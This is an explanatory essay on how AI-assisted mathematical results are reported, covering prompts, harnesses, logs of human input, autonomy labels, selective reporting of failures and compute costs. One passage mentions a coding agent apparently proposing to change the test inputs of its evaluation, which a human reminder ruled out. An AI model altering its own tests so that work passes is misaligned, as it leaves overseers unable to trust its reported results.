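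OpenAI researcher Aaron Lou said that an internal version of Codex had independently found essentially the same counterexample. According to Boldt's reference list, Lou's post, also dated July 20, released the prompt. Outsiders could not use that version of Codex, though. They could use Claude Fable 5, but did not have Alpöge's prompt.

An undated prompt is also weak evidence of independent discovery. Once Alpöge had posted, anyone who asked a model for a counterexample knew that one existed. To support a claim of independence, a developer should publish the time of the first prompt and say whether the model could search the web.

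*Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro was told that the Jacobian conjecture was false and asked whether there might therefore be a small counterexample to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture. The model found a counterexample in four variables with no further human input. Mathematicians already knew that the Gaussian Moments Conjecture implies the Jacobian conjecture, so the information in the prompt was enough to show that a counterexample existed. Finding a small one was still a real achievement, but a report that mentioned only the lack of later human input would omit how the prompt helped.

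The timing of OpenAI's first prompt on the Navier–Stokes problem was publicly disputed in September. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had worked on the problem with Alpöge, asked OpenAI when it had sent that prompt. According to Buckmaster's account, which Willison quotes, OpenAI eventually answered that it had done so within the past few days, after information about Buckmaster and Alpöge's work had reached the company. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied that their work had influenced OpenAI, telling Scientific American, "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models." Even if that is right, a rumour of success can affect which problem a company spends its computing power on.

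### What has to accompany a prompt

To rerun a prompt, an outsider needs several other pieces of information, and the cycle double cover release supplied only some of them.

A report should at least name the model, and preferably give a dated version, because companies can update a model without renaming it. OpenAI gave the name GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra but no dated version. It also gave no settings, such as how long each agent could work or how much randomness the software allowed in the model's choice of words.

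The tools matter because a model that can run code can test thousands of small graphs before trying to prove anything. OpenAI asked for "computational sanity checks" in its prompt, which suggests that the agents could run code, but neither document lists their tools. The prompt does include the rule on web searches. A log of the searches would show whether the agents followed it and which papers they opened.

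The largest gap is the harness. The prompt includes an instruction to use "multiagent v2", evidently the name of software for coordinating agents, but neither document explains what it does. An outsider who pasted the same two pages into an ordinary chat window would be running a different experiment. The harness code would show how the agents exchanged messages, what happened when one failed and when the process stopped. Jiang and colleagues argue for this reason that researchers should evaluate the whole workflow instead of the model alone, and record the version of each part.

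Even with all of this, two runs can come out differently. A language model writes one token, or small piece of text, at a time. It assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the software usually picks one partly at random. An early difference of one word can lead an agent to try another method. With 64 agents the effect grows, because the lead agent decides what to try next from what the others send back, and small differences in timing can change what it sees first. Search results change too. Turning off the random choice doesn't always make two runs match, since the hardware may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and the tiny rounding differences can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is picked.

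One failed rerun is weak evidence against a reported result. If a prompt works 30% of the time, an outsider who tries it once will probably fail, even though the developer's success was real. Developers can address this by running the prompt several times and publishing the success rate.

Jiang and colleagues also distinguish rerunning the process from independently reconstructing the argument. Van den Essen did such a reconstruction for the Jacobian counterexample, showing how someone could find one with elementary mathematics and no AI. This kind of work helps people understand the result, but it cannot show how Alpöge and Claude found it.

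### Measuring what a prompt contributed

Reading a prompt shows what information it contains. To find out how much that information helped, someone has to take it away and see what happens. For the cycle double cover conjecture, the test could use four versions of the prompt:

- the bare conjecture, with its definitions
- the conjecture and the instruction to assume that a proof exists
- both of these, with the instructions on agents and persistence
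- the full prompt, including the list of approaches and the error checks

The researcher would run each version many times on the same model, with the same tools, and have graders judge the proofs without knowing which version produced them. If the model succeeded about as often with the bare conjecture as with the full prompt, the rest of the prompt would have contributed little. A jump in the success rate between the third version and the fourth would mean that the specialist knowledge had helped.

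Developers also need to test each version of the prompt with the same amount of computing. If a single agent given only the bare conjecture finds a proof 2% of the time, 64 agents working independently have a 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%, chance of finding at least one. If developers ran the full prompt on 64 agents and the bare conjecture on one, they would attribute to the wording an improvement that came mostly from the number of attempts.

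The test also needs a fair number of runs. Ten failures in a row with the bare conjecture would not be decisive, because a prompt that succeeds 26% of the time still fails ten times in a row about 5% of the time.

Outsiders face a further difficulty because the proof is now public. A newer model may have learned it in training, and an older one could find it online. Outsiders would have to use a model trained before July 2026 and block its access to the web, or run the test on a different problem that has no published solution.

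Nobody seems to have published this test for the cycle double cover conjecture or the Jacobian counterexample. OpenAI's two documents on the graph theory proof describe one successful prompt and report no runs with a shorter one. Ulyanov's success with a similar prompt is not a substitute, because it involved a different problem and a different model, and Ulyanov did no run without the prompt or the extra hints.

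The closest comparison is between Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on the 2025 Olympiad problems with and without Huang and Yang's harness. The harness probably accounts for much of the improvement, but separate teams ran the two tests with different prompts and different amounts of computing, so the results do not show how much the harness, the prompts and the computing each contributed. Jiang and colleagues also cite early experiments in which changing the form of the prompt, such as by asking for step-by-step reasoning, materially changed models' scores on standard tests. Those experiments show that wording can matter, but not how much it matters on an open research problem.

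OpenAI was in the best position to run the comparison for the cycle double cover conjecture. It had the exact model and harness, and it could have run the comparison before the proof became public. At just under an hour per run, forty runs of the full prompt would have taken less than two days.

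## Reporting human guidance and how much the model did alone

A published prompt shows only what the model was given at the start. People often give it more input during the work, and a developer may summarize all of that input in a phrase such as "limited human supervision". The model's share of the credit for the result depends on what that input contained.

### Kinds of help after the first prompt

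One useful test is whether a fixed script could have sent the person's message without anyone reading the model's work. If so, the person added only persistence, which a harness can supply. Otherwise, they added some judgement or mathematics. Most kinds of input can be of either type, as these invented examples show.

| Input | Little effect on the model's credit | Large effect |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a retry | "Try again", ten times, whatever the model wrote | "Try again", from an expert, only when the proof is wrong |
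| Pointing to an earlier attempt | "Continue from your last draft" | "The idea in attempt 17 is the right one" |
| Passing on an expert's objection | "A reader found this hard to follow" | "Lemma 2 fails when n = 4" |
| Supplying a lemma | A standard inequality from a textbook | The step at which every earlier attempt failed |
| Choosing the best output | A choice between two correct proofs, for style | Finding the one correct proof among fifty |
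| Rewriting the text | Clearer notation and more references | A real argument in place of the word "clearly" |

An expert who asks for a retry only when a proof is wrong is also telling the model that it made a mistake, which models often fail to detect on their own. A fair report would say that the model found the proof with an expert checking it. If an expert pointed to the right attempt, a fair report would credit the model with the idea and the expert with recognising its value.

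Objections and lemmas are easier to credit because they usually concern a particular step. The developer can identify the step, state who supplied the objection or lemma, and credit the model with the rest. Choosing among outputs doesn't change the proof, but a reader who doesn't know about the choice will overestimate how reliable the model is. Rewriting can hide a gap that a person filled, so the developer should publish the model's own text alongside the finished paper.

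### Olympiad Problem 6

A few short messages from a person can turn a model's failure into a solution. In *Vibe Reasoning*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe how they guided two models through Problem 6 of the 2025 Olympiad, which the AI systems had failed to solve that summer. The problem is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a grid of 2,025 by 2,025 squares so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square.

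On its own, GPT-5 used the formula 2n − 2 and answered 4,048. A person then told it to check its answer with code, starting with small grids. For n = 4 the formula gives 6, but the search found a solution with 5, so GPT-5 dropped the formula. Its next guess was also wrong. The person then pointed out that 2,025 is 45² and suggested looking only at perfect squares. For n = 4, 9, 16 and 25 the smallest numbers are 5, 12, 21 and 32, which fit the formula n + 2√n − 3. For n = 2,025 this gives 2,025 + 90 − 3 = 2,112, the correct answer.

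A script could have sent the advice to use code. The hint about perfect squares is a harder case because a person picked the right property at the right moment. Wu and colleagues argue that the hint is a general heuristic, since one can always ask what is special about a number. A script could work through primes, squares and powers of two in turn. Solutions had also been public for months, so it matters whether the person who gave the hint had seen one.

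The researchers then switched to Gemini 3 Pro to prove that no smaller number works. The proof uses a "fooling set", a collection of squares placed so that no tile can cover two of them. A fooling set of 2,112 squares therefore requires at least 2,112 tiles. In the main text, Wu and colleagues write that the human "never provided mathematical content", but they correct this in an appendix note. In the full record, the human seems to have told the model directly to use a fooling set, to save time and money after earlier failures. Some later hints were also specific to the problem.

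Wu and colleagues condensed and edited the dialogue in their main text, and a reader of those excerpts alone would have thought that the model chose the method. They deserve credit for the note and for releasing the full record. They maintain that the model could have reached the method by working through its own list of strategies, which may be true, but the recorded run doesn't test it.

They also compare two attempts to find the answer with GPT-5. In the successful one, the person asked early on whether the code was accurate, which exposed a bug. In the failed one, nobody asked and a bug remained. The comparison suggests that one well-timed question can decide the outcome, although two attempts are too few to rule out luck.

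The amount of help a problem needs also changes as models improve. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report that by January 2026 a newer version of Gemini Deep Think had solved Problem 6 with simple prompting and no internet access. They caution that the problem had been public for six months by then.

### First Proof, from the entrants' side

First Proof is a project by 11 mathematicians to find out how well AI can do research-level mathematics. For the first round, they took ten lemmas (intermediate results on the way to larger theorems) from papers they had not yet released. They posted the lemmas on February 5, 2026, with a deadline of February 13. The rules did not allow people to help the models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*.

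OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company's entry used an internal model that was still in training and improved during the week. The model solved problems 9 and 10 early on, then problem 6, and problem 4 two days after that. OpenAI's staff were prompting a series of versions, although its announcement refers to "an internal model".

OpenAI said that it had run the model with "limited human supervision", which covered several kinds of help:

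- Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked fruitful in an earlier attempt.
- After hearing from experts, they asked the model to expand or clarify parts of some proofs.
- They passed material back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for checking, formatting and style.
- For some problems they submitted the best of a few attempts, as judged by people.

The suggested strategies probably matter most. A person who passes an idea from an earlier version of the model to a later one is telling the later version what to try, even if the idea came from a model. The requests to clarify are harder to judge. OpenAI said they were meant to make the reasoning easier to verify, but asking the model to expand a weak step can also lead it to repair that step. Only the exact messages would show whether this happened.

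OpenAI admitted that its process was "not as clean as we would like" for a controlled evaluation. According to The Stack, its researchers had not kept clear records of the transcripts. OpenAI later added an appendix of prompts to its proofs, but described the prompts as an attempt to "simulate" its staff's exchanges with the models. It also devised a prompting strategy meant to produce similar results without human help. The Stack reports that OpenAI had tried this strategy on only one of the proofs.

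Google DeepMind's entry was Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini Deep Think. One part writes a solution, another looks for errors and a third revises the draft. They repeat this until the checker approves the solution or the system reaches a preset limit. Feng and colleagues report that they pasted in the problem statements unchanged and filtered the answers through a checking prompt they had fixed in advance. This prompt also produced the typesetting code, so nobody had to reformat the text. Google's team said the method involved "absolutely no human intervention", according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*.

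Google ran Aletheia twice, using a different underlying model each time. According to a majority of the experts who graded the answers, one run solved four problems and the other five. Taking the better answer to each problem gives six, the figure Google reported, though two of the seven experts who judged problem 8 did not accept its solution. The reported figure therefore depends on people choosing between answers after the runs had finished. This doesn't affect who found the proofs, but someone who ran Aletheia once should have expected four or five correct solutions. Feng and colleagues publish the results of both runs, so readers can check this.

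### Why outsiders could not verify either account

OpenAI at first thought that six of its proofs were probably correct, but it withdrew its confidence in the proof of problem 2 after the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians. Outsiders could help correct that mistake because they could read the proof, but they had no comparable way to check what OpenAI's staff had typed to the model.

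Google had published its prompts and outputs, but outsiders could not confirm that these were complete. Although a transcript can show that somebody intervened, an independent person has to watch the run or carry it out to confirm that nobody did. Outsiders could do neither with these two systems, so the organisers decided to prompt the models themselves in the next round.

In the organisers' own tests, the best public models proved two of the ten lemmas, and Scientific American reports that outside groups who built harnesses managed only one more. Google and OpenAI together solved about eight. Better models or harnesses could explain the gap, but so could undisclosed help from mathematicians.

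Results from other systems reduce some of the doubt about how much help OpenAI's model had. The two lemmas that GPT-5.2 Pro, a public model, had already proved for the organisers were problems 9 and 10, so it is easy to believe that OpenAI's stronger model could prove them alone. Aletheia solved problem 5, and researchers at the software company Cursor produced a proof of problem 6 that Feng and colleagues describe as autonomous. These results make it more plausible that OpenAI's model needed little help with problems 5 and 6, but they don't show what help it had. There was no such comparison for problem 4.

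Feng and colleagues, who work for a competitor, write that OpenAI had used "undisclosed human guidance". The criticism is partly fair, because OpenAI disclosed the kinds of guidance it gave but not the content. Google's account is more useful than OpenAI's because it describes a definite procedure. Anyone who later gets access to Aletheia can repeat it and see whether the results are similar.

### Erdős problem 728

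Sometimes the evidence that a model worked alone is one person's account. Problem 728 comes from a website of more than a thousand questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. It asks how large a + b − n can be if a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where a! means the product of all whole numbers from 1 to a. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, describes how the problem became the first Erdős problem that mathematicians regarded as fully solved by AI alone.

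On January 4, 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a formal proof on the website's forum. GPT-5.2 Pro had written an informal argument, and Aristotle, a system made by the company Harmonic, had turned it into Lean. But the website's wording of the problem was vague, and forum users decided that Barreto had proved only a partial result. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the version they now considered correct. Its answer was yes, and by January 6 Aristotle had produced a new formal proof.

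Some people then believed that the new proof had used a human's mathematical observation, and so that the AI systems had not solved the problem alone. Barreto said that this was a misunderstanding and that the systems had received no such observation. Tao vouched that the systems had produced the result autonomously, and the forum accepted this.

The forum thread is public, so anyone can check the order of events. The crucial question is what Barreto typed on January 5, and to answer it the forum relied mainly on Barreto's explanation and Tao's support. Sothanaphan links to the ChatGPT conversation behind the write-up of the proof. Publishing the conversation behind the proof itself would be the most direct way to settle such a dispute.

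Even on Barreto's account, the model had help from the forum, which worked out what the question should be, and from Barreto, who told it to build on its earlier argument. Neither supplied a step of the proof, so calling the proof autonomous seems reasonable. A report should still mention both contributions, because a model given only the vague wording might have stopped at the partial result.

### Logs of human input

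A log of each human input would prevent most of these arguments. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) provides a good example from interpretability, the study of how models work internally. In one experiment, the researchers had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, improve a tool for predicting another model's decisions. The agent tried 78 versions over about 25.5 hours with 22 human inputs, which the researchers sorted by type and effect.

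| Type | Number | Content | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup and process | 15 | Starting and restarting the agent, reminders to record results, permission to edit more files | The permission made at least two later improvements possible |
| Research direction | 3 | Two calls for bolder ideas and encouragement to try one particular method | One call led to an important improvement; the other inputs led only to failures |
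| Constraint | 1 | A reminder not to change the test inputs | Ruled out one of the agent's proposals |
| Code | 3 | Faster evaluation software and confirmation of a bug fix | Experiments ran five times as fast |

The most important message was "try more radical approaches", which a person sent after watching 21 experiments make no progress. It contained no technical idea and a script could have sent it, but the timing reflected human judgement. The agent responded with a new technique that beat the best existing method for the first time. Seven hours later, a similar call for ground-breaking ideas led to four and a half hours of experiments that all made the results worse. Reporting only the successful message would exaggerate how much such encouragement helps.

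In the main text, Zhong and colleagues write that people gave "no method-specific guidance", but their log shows that people encouraged the agent to try a method called the backward lens. The agent had already considered this method and given it a low priority, and it turned out not to help. Readers can check this only because the researchers logged it.

Sorting the human inputs by type alone would have been misleading, because permission to edit more files, which seems administrative, contributed more to the final tool than two of the three inputs about research direction.

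*Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues, October 2026) went further and described human input separately for each part of the work. The paper studies how many attention heads a very simple model needs to compute a given yes-or-no function of a string of bits. Attention heads are the components of a language model that combine information from different positions in a text. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did the mathematics.

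For the main theorems, the authors first put considerable effort into stating the problem precisely. They then sent the agent one long prompt, adapted from OpenAI's prompt for the cycle double cover conjecture, with web search turned off. They gave no further input until the agent delivered its answer more than nine and a half hours later.

The authors asked the agent to translate the results into Lean, which took it 22 minutes. People then chose which theorems to keep, checked that the formal statements meant what they should and reorganised the code.

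People did more to guide the search for a counterexample. The theorems include a lower limit on the number of heads, and the authors decided to look for a function that needs more heads than this limit. The agent found a 128-bit example from a one-line request. The authors then asked for smaller examples that would be easier to prove in Lean, and the agent eventually got down to ten bits. A single description for all three parts of the paper would have overstated the guidance behind the theorems or understated it for the counterexample.

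According to a footnote, the authors had already obtained the results in an earlier run, and the log comes from a later run that had no access to the first. The log is useful evidence that the model could produce the theorems again without help, but it is not a record of the original discovery. People who already know the results may write a better prompt without meaning to. The authors say their prompt did not reveal the expected results, and they print it in full so that readers can check.

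An author who keeps no log has to rely on memory. *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n^2) Steps* (2026) proves how long a certain random process takes to become thoroughly mixed. Its author describes about three days of intensive work with Codex to find and organise the proof, and another day of repairs, "according to the author's reconstruction". The work included testing shortcuts and dropping false claims when counterexamples turned up. The account is open about the author's directing role, but it does not make clear whether the author or the agents found the counterexamples, which would change how much credit each deserves.

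A useful log entry gives the time, the person's exact words, what they had seen beforehand and what changed afterwards. For the invented network proof, one entry might read: "5 h 40 min. Staff mathematician, after reading six drafts: 'Lemma 2 fails when n = 4. Assume the network is connected.' Model repaired draft 3; we dropped the other five." Software can record the typed message, but someone has to write down the decision to drop five drafts, preferably at the time, because it isn't part of any message to the model.

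### Google DeepMind's scale and interaction cards

Few readers will read a long log, so researchers have also proposed short labels. Feng and colleagues took the idea from the standard levels for self-driving cars, but they use two scales, one for how much the model did alone and one for how important the result is, because a model can solve a trivial problem alone or help with an important one.

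A letter gives the level of autonomy:

- **H**, primarily human: people produced the core mathematics, and the AI's contribution was minor.
- **C**, collaboration: people and AI both contributed something essential.
- **A**, essentially autonomous: AI produced the core mathematics without essential human intervention.

A number gives the mathematical significance:

- **0:** negligible novelty, at the level of an Olympiad problem or a student exercise
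- **1:** a new result, but too slight for a research paper
- **2:** publishable in a reputable journal
- **3:** a major advance, of the kind that the top five mathematics journals publish
- **4:** a landmark of the kind that comes once in a generation

They rate one of their own papers A2. It calculates certain constants in arithmetic geometry, and Aletheia produced all of its mathematics. People wrote the final text of this and every other paper in the study, because the mathematicians involved believe that only humans can take responsibility for a paper. They rate Aletheia's solution of Erdős problem 1051, which came out of a survey of 700 open problems, A1. The second scale is useful here because the headline "AI solves decades-old Erdős problem autonomously" would be accurate, even though the developer considers the result too slight to publish on its own.

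The letters are more open to dispute. One paper, on an algorithm for making decisions under uncertainty, needed a numerical bound. Mathematicians had found one that was good enough, but Aletheia found a better one than any other AI system or person had. Feng and colleagues still rate the paper H2, because they consider the AI's part small and think the human authors could have supplied it themselves. The part may have been small, but the mathematicians' own attempts had produced a weaker bound, so it is unclear how Feng and colleagues know that the authors could have found the better one.

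Feng and colleagues propose a Human-AI Interaction Card to supplement the labels. The card lists in order what the people asked or did and what each AI system produced, and links to the raw prompts and outputs. The card for the A2 paper has three requests, each followed by a fully correct solution.

Cards can still make the work look tidier than it was. Feng and colleagues write that their interactions were "clean enough" to fit on cards, but elsewhere they describe one of the same interactions as "too messy to replicate exactly". They also mention in a footnote that, for a paper by Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo, other models received the same prompt, but Lee and Seo found only Aletheia's output useful. The card shows Aletheia's answer but not the others, an omission that a line for discarded outputs would fix.

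### One mixed case on three scales

The messy interaction led to a paper that extends problem 1051, which asks whether certain rapidly converging series must have irrational sums. Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Researcher*, offer another scale to compare with Google's. It has five levels, which describe how a researcher works with AI:

- Level 0: the researcher uses no AI.
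- Level 1: AI answers questions.
- Level 2: AI writes text or code for the researcher to review.
- Level 3: AI carries out whole tasks, and the researcher reviews each one and assigns the next.
- Level 4: AI follows a research plan for hours or days, with occasional steering.

The table follows Google's card for the paper. The levels in the last column apply Zimmer and colleagues' definitions but are not their own ratings.

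| Step | Who did it | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Solved the original problem | Aletheia, at a person's request | 3 |
| Proved a broader version and asked for a "meaningful, interesting generalization" | People | 0 |
| Proposed a still broader version, with reasons but no rigorous proof | Gemini Deep Think | 1 |
| Broadened it again, proved it and showed that the results were optimal | People | 0 |

Google labels the whole paper C2. Zimmer and colleagues' scale doesn't give it a single level, which is consistent with their statement that researchers may use different levels within one project. The two scales also measure different things. Google rates the solution of the original problem as essentially autonomous, but under Zimmer and colleagues' definitions it is only Level 3, because a person set a single task and reviewed the answer. A company could choose whichever scale made its result sound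 more impressive.

The C2 label also covers a very different division of labour in Lee and Seo's paper on ways of choosing points in a network so that no two are linked. For the paper's harder part, Aletheia supplied the overall strategy and several key lemmas, and Lee and Seo worked out the details and found simpler proofs. In the paper on problem 1051, AI solved the starting case and suggested a direction, and people proved the general theorem. Someone deciding whether to trust a model with strategy or with rigorous proof would draw opposite lessons from the two papers, but the label does not distinguish them.

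The problem is worse for more important results. A landmark proof by a mathematician and a model would be labeled C4 whether the model contributed a tenth or nine-tenths of the essential ideas. A separate label for each main step, as in the table above, would be more informative and add only a few lines.

López-Corona (2026), in *From Authorial Mathematics to Studio Mathematics*, argues that no measure of collaboration or automation shows whether people are in charge of a result. He instead proposes five conditions: people must be able to trace where the result came from, reconstruct the decisive reasoning, find and assess errors, stop or withdraw the result, and take public responsibility for it. He presents these as a design for governance, not a tested measure.

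The extension of problem 1051 probably meets these conditions well, because its human authors completed the proof themselves and Google published the main prompts and outputs. Problem 728 is less clear. The formal proof was ready on January 6, and the case for calling it autonomous was as strong then as it is now. But the proof was in Lean, which few mathematicians can read easily. Sothanaphan later used ChatGPT to extract a readable proof from a simplified version of the Lean file, checked it by hand and revised it several times. This meant that a person could explain the argument and answer for it, though it did not change how much the AI systems had done alone.

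## Reporting failed attempts, selection and cost

Even a complete log of what a person typed during a successful run can mislead readers about the model, because it leaves out the runs that failed. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) quote Tao's remark in a 2026 lecture that "successes are announced and failures are not."

### How failures go missing

Selective reporting can happen at three levels. A developer may run a model many times on one problem and report only the run that worked, which makes the model look more reliable than it is. It may try many problems and report only the ones the model solved, which makes the model look more broadly capable than it is. Or it may obtain many results and announce only the best few, which makes the typical result look more important than it is. One project can do all three. For example, a company could try 200 problems 50 times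 each, for a total of 10,000 attempts, solve 20 of the problems and announce only the best three solutions.

The calculation for the imaginary Olympiad team works for any number of attempts. If each of N independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 2% and N = 100, this is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, so a developer whose model fails 98% of the time will probably still have a success to report. The same formula applies if the developer tries 100 different problems once each, with a 2% chance of success on each.

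### Why real attempts are not independent

Copies of a model have the same knowledge gaps and habits, and they usually start from the same prompt. Problems also differ in difficulty. A model that succeeds in 2% of its attempts across 100 problems might have a 2% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, in which case 100 attempts at each would solve about 87 of them. Or it might always solve two of the problems and never the other 98, in which case 100 attempts at each would still solve only two.

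Adamczewski, of the research group Epoch AI, and Bloom, the mathematician who runs the Erdős problems website, have published the results of testing five models on 68 open conjectures, which Bloom chose for their interest and difficulty. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other models resolved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets or different settings.

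| Conjecture | Successful attempts by Astra |
|---|---|
| Problem 74 | 6 of 6 |
| Problem 126 | 4 of 4 |
| Problem 1 | 2 of 4 |
| Problem 548 | 1 of 3 |
| Problem 571 | 1 of 3 |
| 56 other conjectures, with two to five attempts each | 0 of 172 |

Together these are 14 successes in 192 attempts, or about 7%. If every attempt had a 7% chance of success, the probability of 172 failures in a row would be about two in a million. The budgets varied, but hardly enough to explain that. Astra could solve a few of these problems nearly every time, most of them not at all, and a small group often enough that another attempt was worth paying for.

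A pooled success rate would hide this pattern, so developers should report attempts and successes for each problem. *Bolzano* (2026), which describes a system that finds open questions in research papers and tries to answer them, reports 3,800 attempts across its four automated experiments. Totals like this are helpful, but the same total could come from one attempt at each of 3,800 problems or 100 attempts at each of 38, which would be very different experiments.

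### Finding the right answer among the wrong ones

More attempts help only if someone or something can recognise a correct one. Suppose that 100 drafts include two correct proofs, and that an automatic checker accepts every correct proof but also one in ten of the wrong ones. It will accept about 12 drafts, about ten of them wrong. A developer that picked one of these at random would get a correct proof about one time in six.

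Lean removes most of this difficulty. Adamczewski and Bloom accepted a proof only if a separate program confirmed that it proved the exact statement they had set. But a model may find a correct argument and fail to translate it into Lean, perhaps because Lean's library lacks a standard theorem that the argument needs. They warn that their scores may therefore substantially underestimate the models' mathematical ability.

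Without a formal proof, an expert has to read the drafts, and the developer should count the expert's time as part of the cost.

### Google DeepMind's survey of 700 problems

Google DeepMind has given one of the most detailed accounts of its own system's failures. From December 2 to 9, 2025, it ran Aletheia on all 700 problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report what happened to the answers:

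- Aletheia returned 212 answers that its own checking step had passed as potentially correct.
- Mathematicians found 12 of these too ambiguous to grade, which left 200.
- Of the 200, 137 were fundamentally wrong and 63 were technically correct.
- Of the 63, 50 relied on a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended, often one that made it trivial.
- The other 13 answered the intended question.

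In this first account, five of the 13 answers were apparently new and eight problems already had solutions in the literature. By March 2026 the team had found an earlier solution to one of the five, so Feng and colleagues give the split as four and nine in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*. Two of the four new answers solve a whole problem, and the other two solve one part of a problem.

The totals add up, although the first round of human grading left only 27 candidates for closer study and the team eventually called 63 technically correct. Presumably the graders had already set aside many valid proofs that answered the wrong question.

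The table shows how the result changes with the definition of success and the denominator, using the March figures for new solutions.

| Definition of success | Number | Share of 700 problems | Share of 200 gradable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technically correct | 63 | 9.0% | 31.5% |
| Correct as intended | 13 | 1.9% | 6.5% |
| New, in whole or in part | 4 | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| New and complete | 2 | 0.3% | 1.0% |

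The same week of work gives some basis for both the headline "AI answers 63 open Erdős problems correctly" and the headline "AI fails on 99.7% of open Erdős problems". Someone thinking of running Aletheia on another long list of problems needs its success rate across all 700. The rate among the 200 answers left after Aletheia discarded the rest is more useful to a mathematician deciding whether to read one of them.

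None of these percentages precisely measures what the model can prove. Nobody graded drafts for the 488 problems on which Aletheia returned nothing promising, so any correct proof that its checker rejected counts as a failure. Most of the first human graders were not specialists in the relevant areas and worked quickly, so they may have rejected some good answers too. However, the team judged that none of the four new answers would make a research paper by itself.

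The count also depended on when the team stopped checking. At one point the team had nine apparently new solutions, but further literature searches reduced these to five and then four. A company that announced its results before doing those searches could have reported all nine in good faith.

Feng and colleagues say they emphasised these figures on Tao's advice. They add that arguments for AI "accelerating science" often cite only cases where AI was faster than a person, and leave out the hours people spent checking wrong answers and looking for earlier solutions. Their own research papers show the same kind of selection. Three grew out of unexpected successes in a wider test on research problems, most of which the AI made no progress on by itself.

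### Comparing models on problems that one has already solved

Selection can also distort comparisons between models. Feng and colleagues gave Gemini Deep Think the 13 problems that Aletheia had answered correctly, and it solved eight while using about twice as much computing. This is useful evidence that Aletheia's harness helps, but the comparison favours Aletheia because the list excluded any problem that Deep Think could solve and Aletheia could not.

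A similar difficulty arose in August 2026, when OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had solved ten open problems. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blog thezvi reproduces a post in which Levent Alpöge said that Claude Fable 5 had solved five of the ten within 24 hours, with a generic prompt and no internet access. Some commentators concluded that Astra was no great advance.

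Alpöge's test shows that an existing model could solve several of the problems. However, Alpöge already knew that an AI system could solve all ten, while OpenAI had found them by trying its model on a longer list that included problems it failed to solve. A fair comparison would give both models OpenAI's complete list, including the failures, and the same budget. thezvi argues that OpenAI should have run such a control with its earlier model, Sol, and suspects that OpenAI skipped it because the result would have been worse marketing.

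### How many problems OpenAI tried

In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* called its results "a selection" but did not list the problems tried or say how many there were. OpenAI's Noam Brown wrote on social media, "And yes we did try other major problems without success," and added that the company had not spent much on each problem. Readers therefore know only that OpenAI tried more than ten problems.

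OpenAI reported more in October, after AGMAI asked companies to count their failures. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company grouped its papers into 372 sets of results and said it had given the model about 4,000 problems. That is a success rate of about 9%.

The rate falls to about 6% if only full solutions count as successes. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 problems (about 234 of the 4,000) and special cases for another 27%. By October 10, four days after the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

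Even 6% is remarkable for open research problems, and the October figures are much more informative than the August ones. But the conclusions readers can draw from them are limited without knowing how OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems. Solving 6% of a list of famous conjectures would be a much greater achievement than solving 6% of a list of minor questions from the last pages of recent papers.

### What the $2,000 covered

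OpenAI also said that the tokens "needed to find solutions" for the ten August results would cost roughly $2,000 at the rates it charges programmers for using Sol. This was the total for all ten problems, or $200 each on average. Willison took it to mean up to $2,000 for each problem, which would make the total up to $20,000.

OpenAI's wording settles some questions about the figure and leaves others open:

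- **Finding the ten arguments.** The figure covers this.
- **Failed attempts at the same ten problems.** This is unclear, since the tokens "needed" could mean every attempt or only the one that worked.
- **Problems that the model did not solve.** The figure leaves these out, since it refers only to the ten.
- **Papers and formal proofs.** OpenAI describes these as later steps, so the figure probably leaves them out. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote the Lean versions.
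- **Staff time and training the model.** The figure leaves these out, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* also notes.

The $2,000 figure is based on a substitute price, because Astra found the solutions and OpenAI had not yet set a price for it. Adamczewski and Bloom had to use Sol's prices for the same reason, and later found that Astra's actual prices made their runs 1.8 to 2.0 times as expensive. If the same ratio applied to the August work, the $2,000 would become $3,600 to $4,000.

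Their experiment also shows how much failures can add to the cost of a result. The two successful runs cost $218 and $247, an average of about $233, which is close to OpenAI's average of $200. The whole test of 68 conjectures cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per success. Including every extra attempt, they spent over $220,000 to resolve five conjectures, or about $44,000 each.

Even the $20,000 figure seems to be based on the intended limit of $300 per failed run. But because the software was using Sol's prices, the failed runs cost $545 to $572 each, or more than $35,000 in total.

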